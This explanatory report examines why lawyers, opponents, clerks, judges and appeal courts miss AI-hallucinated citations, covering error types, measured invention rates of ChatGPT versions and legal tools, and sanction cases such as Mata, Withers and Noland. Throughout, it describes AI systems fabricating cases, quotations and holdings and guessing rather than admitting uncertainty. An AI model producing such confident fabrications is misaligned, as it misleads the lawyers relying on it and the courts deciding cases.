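# Why courts and judges may fail to detect errors in AI-generated legal filings and rulings

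## How courts check what they are told about the law

Lawyers, court staff and people without lawyers now use AI systems to draft legal documents. These systems sometimes invent court decisions and present them as real, an error researchers call hallucination. If nobody notices, an invented decision in a party's filing can end up in a judge's ruling. The problem became widely known in 2023, when Judge Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca*, sanctioned two New York lawyers and their firm over six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. By late July 2026, a simple database search on the subject returned 475 decisions, according to the lexicographer Garner in *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*.

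The lawyer who signs the document, the opposing side, the judge's law clerk, the judge, and the judges who hear an appeal all have a chance to stop the error. As an illustration, if each of the five missed one invented case in five, independently of the others, about one in 3,000 would get past them all. That figure holds only if everyone checks. If each person assumes that someone earlier has done so, there may be only one check, or none.

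### What a citation is for

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, judges decide new disputes partly by following earlier court decisions. A party who wants a judge to accept a statement of law therefore attaches a citation, which tells readers where to find the earlier decision. In 2026, a government lawyer in a Michigan immigration case cited *Taylor v. Hott*, 724 F. App'x 387, 392 (6th Cir. 2018). If the citation is accurate, Taylor and Hott were the parties, and the decision begins on page 387 of volume 724 of the Federal Appendix, a printed series of federal appeal decisions. The supporting passage should be on page 392, which lawyers call the pincite. The brackets give the court, here the federal appeal court for Michigan and some neighbouring states, and the year.

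Anyone with access to a law library can check every part of a legal citation. If the cited decision comes from a higher court, it can also bind the judge, which means she must follow it whether or not she agrees with it.

The judge found that no case called *Taylor v. Hott* exists. A ruling that relied on it would have lacked a real legal reason. The result might still be right if real decisions supported the same rule, but a reader could not tell that from the ruling. The losing side could not read the case and argue that it differs from their own. Later courts might also follow the ruling, which could spread the invented law under the name of a real case.

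Fake citations can also spread by accident. When the lawyers in *Mata* hired their own lawyers, the new team listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in its first brief, then caught the mistake and corrected it. Castel adds that the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported, that real judges find their names on bogus opinions, and that a future litigant may defy a ruling by claiming to doubt its authenticity.

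A language model writes by predicting likely text, and citations have such a regular form that a false one looks like a real one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the error to how developers train and grade models, which rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty, as exams often do. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), tied hallucination to facts that tend to appear only once in the training text, but found no statistical reason for models to invent references to publications.

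### The lawyer who signs

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to an American federal court, lawyer or not, certifies that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and believe that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. A signer can be wrong about the law without breaking the rule, but may not make an argument that has no chance of success. Judge Castel held that a fake opinion is not "existing law". The New York conduct rule he applied also bars lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to the court and requires them to correct any they have already made.

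The person who signs a document is best placed to check it, because she can find out how it was written, whether anyone used AI for it, and which of the cited cases anyone has read. Everyone who checks it after her sees only the finished text.

In practice, lawyers who sign filings often trust the colleague who wrote them. Peter LoDuca signed the filing in *Mata*, but Steven Schwartz had written it, with ChatGPT as the only source of its substantive arguments. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than twenty-five years and assumed the research was sound. Schwartz admitted at the hearing that he had searched for the full text of one decision and failed to find it. He said it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case.

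Garner describes a similar practice as ordinary in law firms, where senior lawyers pass citation checking down to junior lawyers and staff. Each person relies on the work of the next, and any of them may now have consulted a chatbot. He would return verification to the senior lawyers instead of adding more layers of review.

The duty continues after filing. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), which Garner recounts, a lawyer had repeatedly denied using AI. The federal appeals court for the western states held that a lawyer who has filed an invented citation must disclose that it was invented, and that quietly replacing it with a real one does not correct the original false statement.

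### The opposing side

Common-law courts leave much of the work of detecting errors to the opposing party, who has a motive to find them that nobody else has. In *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges*, decided on 26 May 2026 (*Order List*, 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed an appeal court for deciding a case on a question that neither side had raised. The justices wrote that federal courts rely on the parties to "frame the issues for decision", and treated this as a feature that distinguishes the adversarial system from the inquisitorial one.

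That principle governs only which questions a judge may answer, so a judge is still free to look up a citation. But it probably makes judges less likely to check, because a busy judge has little reason to question a statement of law that the other side accepts.

So the opponent should read the cases in the other side's filing and tell the court where they fall short. Opponents traditionally trusted that the cases existed. Avianca's lawyers showed how well this check can work. Two weeks after the false filing, they reported in a five-page reply that they could not find most of the cases and that the few they had found did not support the points for which Mata's lawyers cited them. They listed seven decisions by name. Castel then ran his own search, failed to find several of the cases, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

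The judge's search also followed a complaint in *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel* (2025), a federal case in Michigan. The plaintiffs pointed out several inaccurate citations in an objection that Kimmel, the defendant, had filed. The court then checked for itself and concluded that he had mischaracterised or invented a substantial amount of his legal authority. It later ordered him to pay $2,900. Opponents have to spend time and money producing such complaints, and Castel put that waste first in his list of harms.

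### The law clerk and the judge

American judges employ law clerks, lawyers who research and draft for them, and the official instructions to clerks are demanding. The *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), published by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, tells clerks to check the relevance and accuracy of the authorities in the briefs, and then to search independently for precedents that the lawyers overlooked. Clerks should read opinions in full and run the useful ones through a citator, a database tool that shows whether a decision is still good law. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers* (2025), a guide for interns and clerks, gives much the same advice, telling them to start from the parties' briefs, verify their positions and look for authority they did not cite.

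How much a clerk checks depends on what the clerk is writing. A bench memo prepares the judge for oral argument. According to the Federal Judicial Center, most judges want it short, often a page or two, and do not expect much independent research in it. It is most often a summary of the briefs, with analysis if the judge asks for it. A clerk who summarises a brief accurately can therefore include an invented case in the memo without having tried to look it up.

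Judges rely on the bench memos their clerks write. *Peek Behind the Curtain* describes the chambers of Judge Callahan of the Ninth Circuit, where active judges average 35 days of oral argument a year. Her four clerks read the briefs, examine the case record and write the memos, which she reviews. A judge who works this way concentrates on the arguments and the decision, and trusts her clerks' reading and the lawyers' honesty. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, an English court adopted another judge's remark that justice depends on the court being able to "rely without question on the integrity of those who appear ...".

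Judge Guido Calabresi of the federal appeals court in New York is less trusting. He once told Garner that his clerks start on every brief by checking the citations. They check whether the lawyer has quoted each authority accurately and whether it supports the lawyer's claim, and they give each one a kind of internal grade. This should catch an invented case, because a clerk has to open a decision to grade it. Calabresi turns to the arguments only afterwards, so he knows how reliable the brief is before its prose can persuade him. Garner believes that many judges quietly grade lawyers in a similar way, but he gives no count, and the modest expectations for bench memos suggest that Calabresi's chambers are stricter than most.

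Chambers have another chance to catch errors before issuing a ruling. The Federal Judicial Center wants a clerk, preferably one who did not work on the court's draft opinion, to check that each case supports the point it is cited for and that the names, volume, page, court and year are right. This check should catch an invented case in the draft. But for most motions (requests for a ruling on a particular point), the judge writes only a short order, dictates reasons aloud, or enters a single word, "Granted" or "Denied". A one-word order has no citations to check, even if a false citation in the brief influenced the ruling.

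### The appeal court

Appeal judges look for errors in the lower court's decision, mainly those that the losing party raises. They largely accept the trial record as it stands. A party who never noticed an invented case will not complain about it, and the principle that the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *Margolin* discourages appeal judges from looking for new issues. If the case is central to the appeal, somebody will probably try to read it, since appeal judges do their own research and often cite decisions that neither side mentioned. A false citation on a minor point in the lower court's reasoning may well go unnoticed.

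Each appeal also brings new briefs with new citations. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Barber v. Morawa* (June 2026) upheld a trial judge's refusal to order a new trial. It also held that it had to impose sanctions because the plaintiff's lawyer had repeatedly submitted fabricated authority. In *Lichfield v. Kubler* (July 2026), another of Garner's examples, a lawyer corrected invented citations only the day after Tenth Circuit judges asked questions at oral argument. The judges wrote that the correction should not have required their questions. Many appeals never reach oral argument. The Federal Judicial Center explains that three federal appeal judges can decide a case on the papers alone if they agree that argument is unnecessary.

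### Where judges find the law themselves

In much of continental Europe and Latin America, by contrast, the parties supply the facts and the judge is responsible for finding the law that governs them, whether or not anyone has cited it. Lawyers there sum this up in the maxim *iura novit curia*, "the court knows the law". Courts there also rely more on codes and statutes and less on single precedents.

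In principle, an invented case in a filing is less dangerous in such a system, because the judge does not depend on the parties for the law. But the difference is one of degree, since a German or French judge still reads the parties' submissions and can be misled by them, and American clerks, as their handbook shows, are also instructed to research independently. A judge who finds the law alone also has only her own research to protect her from error.

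### A check that succeeded: *Daghra v. Hinkley*

The false *Taylor* citation comes from a case in which the court did the checking itself. Izzeddin Daghra, whom American immigration authorities were holding, petitioned a federal court in western Michigan on 1 May 2026 to review his detention (Habeas Dockets, *Daghra v. Hinkley*, 2026). An immigration judge had set bond at $35,000, but an automatic stay suspended that order during an appeal, and Daghra argued that the stay was unconstitutional. The government's lawyer replied that federal courts may not second-guess an immigration judge's decision on bond, and cited *Taylor v. Hott*, with a quotation, as support.

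The stay then expired and the bond order took effect again, so Judge Hala Jarbou dismissed the petition as moot. She could have stopped there, as the citation no longer affected anything. Instead she set out what the court had found, in a passage that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination*:

- The court looked up page 387 of volume 724. It falls inside a different decision, *Atkins v. CGI Technologies & Solutions*, which begins on page 383 and concerns commercial arbitration.
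- It searched for the name and could identify no Sixth Circuit case called *Taylor v. Hott*.
- It searched for the quoted words and could find them in no federal case.

Each search can rule out an innocent mistake. If a lawyer mistyped the page number, a search for the case name would find the real case. If a lawyer attached a genuine passage to the wrong case, a search for the wording would show the error. Invention is the likely explanation only when all of these searches fail. Jarbou concluded that generative AI had probably produced the citation. That conclusion is an inference, because the searches are good evidence that the case does not exist but cannot show who or what invented it.

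The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan (2025) had checked a citation to *Navarro v. Sedgwick* in nearly the same way a year earlier. The database number in the citation led to *Wideman v. Watson*, which does not mention the subject at issue, and the court could not find a case named *Navarro v. Sedgwick* in any court.

None of these searches requires knowledge of immigration law or subpoenas. Errors are harder to detect when a lawyer cites a real case for more than it held, because somebody has to read the case and judge whether it supports the lawyer's claim. Garner expects such errors to make up a larger share of those that remain as lawyers learn to remove the crude ones.

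Jarbou imposed no sanction on the government. She reminded its lawyers that anyone who uses AI must check that the cases exist and that the citations represent them fairly, and told them to keep non-existent cases out of future filings. Seven months earlier, in *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel*, she had ordered the $2,900 payment for a much larger number of bad citations.

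## The errors AI leaves in legal documents and the work of finding them

Judge Jarbou needed three searches to conclude that *Taylor v. Hott* does not exist. Many of the errors that AI leaves in filings take more work than that. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, read American court decisions about false citations and sorted the errors into five types:

- a non-existent citation, which matches no real case
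- a case name mismatch, where the name belongs to one case and the volume and page to another
- an incorrect pincite, where the case is right but the page does not support the claim
- a verbatim misquote, where the quoted words do not appear in the decision
- a content misrepresentation, where a real decision does not support the point for which the lawyer cites it

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a database lookup settles the first two. Someone has to read the decision to settle the other three.

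### Errors that a lookup exposes

In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a 2025 federal case in Nevada, a self-represented litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist. The citation, as Liu and colleagues quote it, has no volume, page or court, so a reader can only search for the name. With a fuller citation, a reader could also run the other searches that Jarbou ran.

A mismatch between a case's name and its citation number is slightly easier to overlook. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* (2025), the plaintiff's lawyer cited a Pennsylvania appeals decision called *Tinch* under the number 2019 WL 1396975. Such numbers come from Westlaw, which along with Lexis is one of the two large commercial databases of American law. This one belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision of a federal court in New York. Someone who checks only that the number leads to a real decision, without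 reading the title, will miss the error.

A failed lookup is weaker evidence that a case is fabricated than it seems, particularly for people who cannot afford Westlaw or Lexis. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots. CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit, could not find 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Most of those were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which CourtListener often cannot match to a decision even when it has the text. Typing errors also cause failed lookups. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as being in volume 216 instead of volume 276, but searching by name would find it. A failed lookup is stronger evidence in Canada, where the free database CanLII covers all the country's courts and is generally complete from 2001 onward. An Ontario tribunal wrote in 2025 that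 checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

Looking up an invented case in a legal database can also return a result. Judge Castel attached the text of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented decisions in *Mata*, to his 2023 ruling. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the fake text and added links to the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. They removed it within days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Both databases have also occasionally linked an invented case name to the real decision at the same volume and page.

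### Errors that only reading exposes

Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer, was defending the Department of Defense in a dispute over which medicines its health programme covers. In December 2025 he saved another document over his draft brief, panicked, and used AI to catch up. The plaintiff complained that the resulting brief contained made-up quotations and misdescribed the cases it cited. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina went through the citations one at a time. The three decisions it examined are all real, so a lookup would have found them.

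Renfer cited pages 295 and 296 of *Sierra Club v. Department of the Interior* for the claim that courts do not admit extra evidence merely because a plaintiff thinks it would help, but the decision ends on page 295. A reader can notice this only in a copy that shows the printed page numbers, which free copies often lack. About a fifth of the decisions that Liu and colleagues' software retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

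A wrong page number in a citation is often a harmless slip. In one of the pre-chatbot briefs, a lawyer cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision when the passage was on page 68. But the reader cannot tell a slip from an invention until she looks through the rest of the decision. In *Sierra Club*, the court did not find Renfer's point anywhere.

The obvious way to check a quotation is to search the cited decision for the quoted words. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* (2025), the plaintiff quoted the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* as recognising courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct", but those words do not appear in the decision. An exact-phrase search is quick, but it also misses genuine quotations if a lawyer has changed a hyphen or marked an omission, so after a failed search someone has to read some of the decision.

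Reading the cited opinion matters most when a false quotation is close to a real sentence. Renfer quoted an appeal court as limiting its review to "the administrative record that was before the agency at the time of its decision". The actual sentence says that review is "typically" limited to the record "available to the agency". It also introduces an exception, and the next lines explain why courts have generally been willing to look outside the record in cases about environmental impact statements. A reader who stopped at the near match would have missed the qualification, which mattered in a dispute about adding to the record.

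A word search cannot expose a misrepresented holding, because the lawyer is paraphrasing. In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), the defendant's lawyer wrote that a Pennsylvania court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had emphasised that a plaintiff must show the precise defamatory words and where they came from. According to Liu and colleagues, the decision contains nothing about identifying a speaker's defamatory words in a complaint. To catch the error, a reader has to work out what the court decided and compare it with the lawyer's sentence. When a second legal expert reviewed 40 of the misrepresentations in the researchers' test set, the two experts agreed on 95% and regarded the rest as borderline. The researchers had planted many of those errors, and real briefs are probably harder to judge, since lawyers have always argued for generous readings of helpful cases.

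### The Fifth Circuit's warning

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief she had drafted largely with AI. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, wrote that AI errors are now often invented quotations or false claims about the law, attributed to real decisions. She contrasted these with fake cases, which are easier to recognise.

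The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in the brief by the lawyer Heather Hersh. She attributed four of the quotations to *Fox v. Vice*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision on legal fees, and two to *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx*, a 1990 Supreme Court decision on sanctions. She also claimed that an earlier Fifth Circuit panel had reversed a sanction in *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, when in fact the panel had affirmed it.

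Errors of this kind are harder to detect because the case name, volume and page all pass a lookup, and a judge who recognises *Fox v. Vice* has less reason to look it up. Reading a decision takes much longer than confirming that it exists, and screening software misses more of these errors than it does invented cases. The brief may also state the law correctly. In *Fivehouse*, the court noted in a footnote that Renfer's legal contentions were valid despite the false quotations, which is partly why it punished him under its general power over misconduct instead of Rule 11. A judge who knew the field could have read his brief without being surprised by any of its legal claims.

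Tracing the source of a false quotation takes more work. Hersh first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and later named several databases. The judges read the summaries of her cases on the free sites she had named and found none of the false quotations.

Elrod gives no count to support her remark, and the available figures support it only in part. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court matters involving AI hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the list held 2,203 matters, and that in 933 of them, about 42%, somebody had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Such misrepresentation is certainly common, but it is less clear that it is new. The list's entry for *Mata*, from 2023, records seven misrepresented cases and a false quotation alongside ten fabricated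 cases. Misrepresentation may have grown since then, or courts may have started to look for it. The list also includes only errors that somebody caught, so errors that are easy to find are probably overrepresented.

Demir's own experiment suggests one way such errors arise. He used 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each with the description of a cited case's holding blanked out, and asked AI models to choose the right holding from a list. In 1,670 of the passages, he replaced the right answer with a similar holding from another case and added the option "none of these". The six text-generating models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Most of these models were inexpensive, and he ran those with a reasoning setting at a low one, so stronger systems might do better. But a model that picks the closest match when no option is right will tend to produce citations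 that look relevant but are wrong, and a hurried reader may well accept them because they look relevant.

### Errors outside the case citations

Some errors concern the facts of the case itself rather than earlier decisions. Hersh's brief stated that the other side had never served a formal motion for sanctions, but it had done so at least 21 days before filing the motion with the court. She also attributed to her opponent, in quotation marks, a concession about when it had produced its records. The judges treated both statements as misstatements of fact. Legal research would not reveal either error. The reader needs the case file, as they would to notice that a draft names someone who is not a party or describes evidence that nobody submitted. The opposing side is well placed to notice these errors because it knows what happened.

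AI systems also invent or misstate legislation. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested AI research tools sold to lawyers, and one answer relied on a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. In *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a Colorado case from November 2025, Charlotin records reliance on a repealed law, along with four fabricated cases and four misrepresented ones. The lawyer had to pay $28,000 in fines and costs. To check a statute, a reader has to find the official text and confirm that it was in force on the relevant date.

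Omissions are even harder to find, because nothing on the page is false. American conduct rules generally require lawyers to tell the court about binding decisions that go directly against their client if the other side has not cited them. An AI draft can omit such a decision without the lawyer learning of it. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* recounts an answer, examined by Magesh and colleagues, in which the research tool Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited in support the case that had overruled it. A reader could have caught the mistake by opening that case, but if the tool had omitted it, she would have needed a citator or her own research. The handbook for federal law clerks calls for that research, but a clerk who only checks the citations in the brief will not find omitted cases.

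### How often AI models invent citations

Liu and colleagues also measured how often ChatGPT invents cases. They collected filings in which courts had found AI hallucinations and wrote 92 prompts like those that might have produced the filings. In one, a woman who cannot afford the court fees objects to a recommendation that she pay them. They gave the prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 resulting case citations in CourtListener and Westlaw.

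Early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. The best version from mid-2024, a release of GPT-4o, invented 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest version tested, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001).

The newer models also included more citations per document and cited more obscure cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 later citations, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. A judge is less likely to know an obscure case from memory, so each citation takes more effort to check.

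The percentages could understate or overstate how often real drafts contain errors. The researchers counted only non-existent cases and name mismatches, so a draft full of false quotations from real cases would have counted as error-free. But they modelled their prompts on filings already known to contain errors, and ordinary requests might produce fewer invented cases. All eight versions were the defaults for people using ChatGPT without paying. Many self-represented litigants probably use those versions, but the results do not show how often paid systems invent cases.

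*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen newer models, including GPT-5.5, released between February and June 2026. Practising lawyers wrote 413 research questions with a checklist for each answer, and the models could search the web and CourtListener. An answer counted as correct only if it met every item on the checklist and its sources were genuine. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly, and the weakest answered 12.6% correctly. Without the search tools, Claude Opus 4.8 answered only 8.7% correctly.

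Wrong or incomplete law was a bigger problem than bad sources. Across all the models, 4.3% of answers met the whole checklist and failed only because a link was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed. In 29.5% of cases, the models missed at least one of the most important items, such as the central legal conclusion. They also did worse when they had to reconcile several or conflicting authorities, with 20.4% of those answers fully correct against 29.9% of the rest. The 4.3% is not comparable with ChatGPT's 6.57%, because it is a share of answers rather than citations and excludes bad sources in answers that also failed for other reasons. Still, the results suggest that search tools shift errors from invented cases towards omissions and misreadings, which take longer to find.

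Evidence from outside the law also gives little reason to expect AI models to stop inventing things soon. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often AI models recommend software packages that do not exist. The rates for five recent models ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, and the lowest was nearly the same as that of the best model of 2024.

Magesh and colleagues found that even paid specialist tools, which retrieve real documents before they write, hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. These figures are now old. LLRX points out that the researchers first circulated the paper in May 2024 and last updated it before Lexis released Protégé and Westlaw released its version of CoCounsel in 2025.

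The newer products still produce errors. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit found mistakes in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel (*United States v. Farris*, described in beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, 2026). Neither that case nor the 2024 tests can show how often these products make errors today. Most reported court incidents involve consumer chatbots, according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), but far more people use chatbots, and lawyers who pay for research tools may also check more carefully.

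### A brief with 30 citations

A low error rate per citation can still mean a high error rate per document. If a model invents each citation with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that an unchecked brief with 30 citations contains at least one invented citation is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance is about 87% at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, and about 31% at 1.23%, the lowest rate in the experiment.

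Errors in an AI-generated legal document are probably not independent, because whatever causes one tends to cause others. Some areas of law are harder for AI models than others. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a test of older models, 66.9% of references to precedents were wrong, compared with 14.8% of references to statutes. Criminal procedure had the highest error rate of any subject. A brief that relies on precedents in a difficult subject will therefore have more errors than average.

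A user can also cause a cluster of errors. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may build its answer on a lay user's mistaken idea of the law. If the user asks for cases that support a rule that does not exist, every citation for that rule will be either invented or misdescribed.

Court records show these errors occurring together. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado case from July 2025, Charlotin counts four fabricated cases, two false quotations and five misrepresented cases. The lawyer had used at least seven AI tools, including Westlaw's.

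Clustering concentrates invented citations in fewer briefs without changing the average number per brief. At a rate of 6.57%, a brief with 30 citations contains about two invented ones on average. If every affected brief contained five, only about 39% of briefs would be affected, compared with 87% without clustering.

This also changes how useful a spot check is. Suppose a clerk picks five of the 30 citations at random and looks them up. If two are invented, she has only a 31% chance of finding at least one. If six are invented, the chance rises to 70%, and finding one is enough to justify checking the rest. Spot checks therefore work best on briefs with many false citations and will usually miss a single one in an otherwise careful document.

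## When the opposing side does not catch the error

The opposing side has a stronger reason than a law clerk to look up every citation in a brief, because discrediting one may help it win. But a court that relies on the parties to catch errors loses this check when the opponent is absent. In some Los Angeles debt cases, for example, the defendant never responds to the lawsuit and so doesn't read the plaintiff's citations.

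An opponent who does take part may lack the means to check. Someone without a lawyer may not suspect that a professional's citations could be false, and may have no access to Westlaw or Lexis. She can search CourtListener for free, but failing to find a case there is only weak evidence that it is fake. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a March 2026 decision, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeal court in Chicago, reminded lawyers that checking is "easier now than ever" because they can submit entire briefs to Westlaw or Lexis, but this doesn't help someone without a subscription. Hoffee and Berman (2026) quote the court's reminder in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*.

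Opposing lawyers have subscriptions to legal databases, but their budgets limit how much they can check. Suppose a lawyer needs one minute to confirm that a case exists, and ten minutes to find the quoted passage and read the text around it. For a brief with 30 citations, confirming that the cases exist takes half an hour, while checking the quoted passages in context takes five hours. In a small dispute, a client may reasonably refuse to pay for the five hours.

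Lawyers also skip parts of a brief that do not seem to affect their client. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Landberg v. City of New York* (2026), in which a woman sued a landowner and the city after tripping on a loose brick. On appeal, her lawyer cited at least three cases that appear to be fictitious and misrepresented the law in ten other places. The city's lawyer told the judges she had read the brief but focused on the part relevant to the city. In *Dec*, the invented cases were in the section on the standard of review, which sets out how closely appeal judges examine the earlier decision. The two sides often agree on that standard, so the opponent has little reason to look up the cases.

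The other side may also have no scheduled opportunity to answer a filing. Heather Hersh, the lawyer whom the Fifth Circuit fined, had used AI to draft a reply brief, which is normally the last brief before the court decides.

### *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*

An opponent who also relies on AI may be no more likely to catch errors than an absent one. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees connected to a solar power project, according to The Star's *Lawyers barred for AI-generated citations to fake cases* (2026). Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the filings and a Mississippi lawyer, serving as "local counsel", who sponsored the out-of-state lawyer and also signed the filings.

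In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock wrote that she could not find six cases that the two sides had cited. The city's lawyers had cited four of them, in a late 2025 request for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) and in a challenge to the size of a legal bill that Aycock had ordered them, not the city, to pay. Withers's lawyers had cited the other two in their opposition to summary judgment. Three of the city's cases were supposedly decisions of Aycock's own court, and the docket number of one, *Buckner v. Walker*, included her initials.

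On 10 December Aycock ordered all four lawyers to produce copies of the cases and explain why she should not sanction them. All four said they learned from this order that their own filings cited invented cases. By then Withers's lawyers had answered the city's motion without pointing out that *Miller v. City of Greenville*, one of the cases supporting it, did not exist.

Kathleen Wilson had written Withers's opposition with First Drafts, an AI program for legal documents. She told Aycock she had not known what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock did not believe her. Kathryn Williams, a partner at a Texas firm, had used AI research software to help write the city's filings. She first said the software was built for the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi, but contradicted herself when Aycock expressed concern. Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify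 the software's output. In 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial*, the lawyer Rob Freund jokes that two clients were in effect paying for ChatGPT to argue against itself.

Neither local lawyer knew that the out-of-state lawyer on the same side had used AI. Shauncey Ridgeway had discussed Wilson's drafts with her but had not checked the citations. Mark McClinton had previously let Williams add his signature to filings he had not read, and he did not know she was filing these. Each document had two lawyers' signatures, but neither lawyer had verified the cases.

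Williams also pointed out that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were not real. Aycock gave her no credit for this, borrowing an Alabama judge's description of such a result as a "stroke of pure luck". On 8 June 2026 she removed all four lawyers from the case, referred them to their disciplinary bodies and imposed these sanctions:

| Lawyer | Role | Fine | Further sanction |
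|---|---|---|---|
| Kathleen Wilson | wrote Withers's filing | $2,500 | two-year ban from appearing in the court; a course on AI and legal ethics |
| Kathryn Williams | wrote the city's filings | $3,500 | two-year ban from appearing in the court |
| Shauncey Ridgeway | local counsel for Withers | $1,000 | none |
| Mark McClinton | local counsel for the city | $1,000 | none |

The clients also suffered. Aycock had been unable to rule on the motion for summary judgment because of the tainted filings, and had cancelled the March trial. Now neither side had a lawyer. Aycock would dismiss Withers's case unless he found a new lawyer by 7 August or told the court that he would represent himself.

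The hearing did not deter Wilson. She apologised to Aycock in January, but in March she filed two documents containing non-existent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

Aycock sanctioned the four lawyers for what they had signed. She did not discuss whether either side should have checked the other's citations.

### What the defendants missed in *Noland*

In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*, decided in September 2025, the California Court of Appeal considered the opposing lawyers' failure to catch fabricated quotations. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, had lost an employment claim and appealed. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, drafted the briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, used other AI systems to check the result for errors, and filed it without reading it. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated.

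Most of the cases Mostafavi cited exist. He attributed a passage about repeated motions for summary judgment to *Schimmel v. Levin*, which never mentions summary judgment. He also quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in it.

The defendants' lawyers answered Noland's arguments and won, but they apparently did not notice the errors until the court ordered Mostafavi to explain himself. One of Noland's main arguments directly contradicted *Le Francois v. Goel*, a California Supreme Court decision, and a lawyer who knew *Le Francois* could have answered it without reading *Schimmel*. A side with a strong case can often win without reading the other side's authorities, so it can't be relied on to catch errors in them.

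The defendants then asked for all their legal fees from the appeal. The judges fined Mostafavi $10,000, payable to the court. They awarded the defendants no fees because the defendants had not alerted the court to the fabrications and had not submitted a declaration stating what the fees were. The defendants did recover their ordinary appeal costs.

In Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025), the legal consultant Joe Stephens mentions only the first reason and concludes that lawyers who miss an opponent's false citations may lose the chance to recover fees. The warning is fair, but the missing declaration might have defeated the request on its own, so it is unclear how much the lawyers' failure to notice the citations cost their clients.

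### The request in *Elizondo*

A federal judge in Texas raised the subject of a duty to detect an opponent's false citations in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025). That was seven weeks before *Noland*, which LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) suggested might be the first decision to touch on such a duty.

After Karina Elizondo sued the city over her firing, the city asked the court to throw out her discrimination claims. Her lawyer, Edward Piña, responded with a brief that cited four cases with badly wrong details and misrepresented what the courts had held. The only accurate citation was one the city had already used in its motion. Judge Garcia Marmolejo found the errors herself. Piña then discovered that a clerk in his office had used AI, and the judge fined him $2,500.

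She also said that the city could have flagged the citations in a reply or a supplemental filing, which would have meant looking up four cases. She did not consider the city's failure to do so sanctionable, but wrote that she expects all parties to alert the court to such errors. She explained that her court in Laredo has one of the busiest dockets in the country and few resources to search for false citations, which could lead to "an outcome unsupported by law" if nobody flags them. She cited two cases in which the opposing party had alerted the court, but no rule requiring parties to do so.

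### Should a lawyer have to check the other side's citations?

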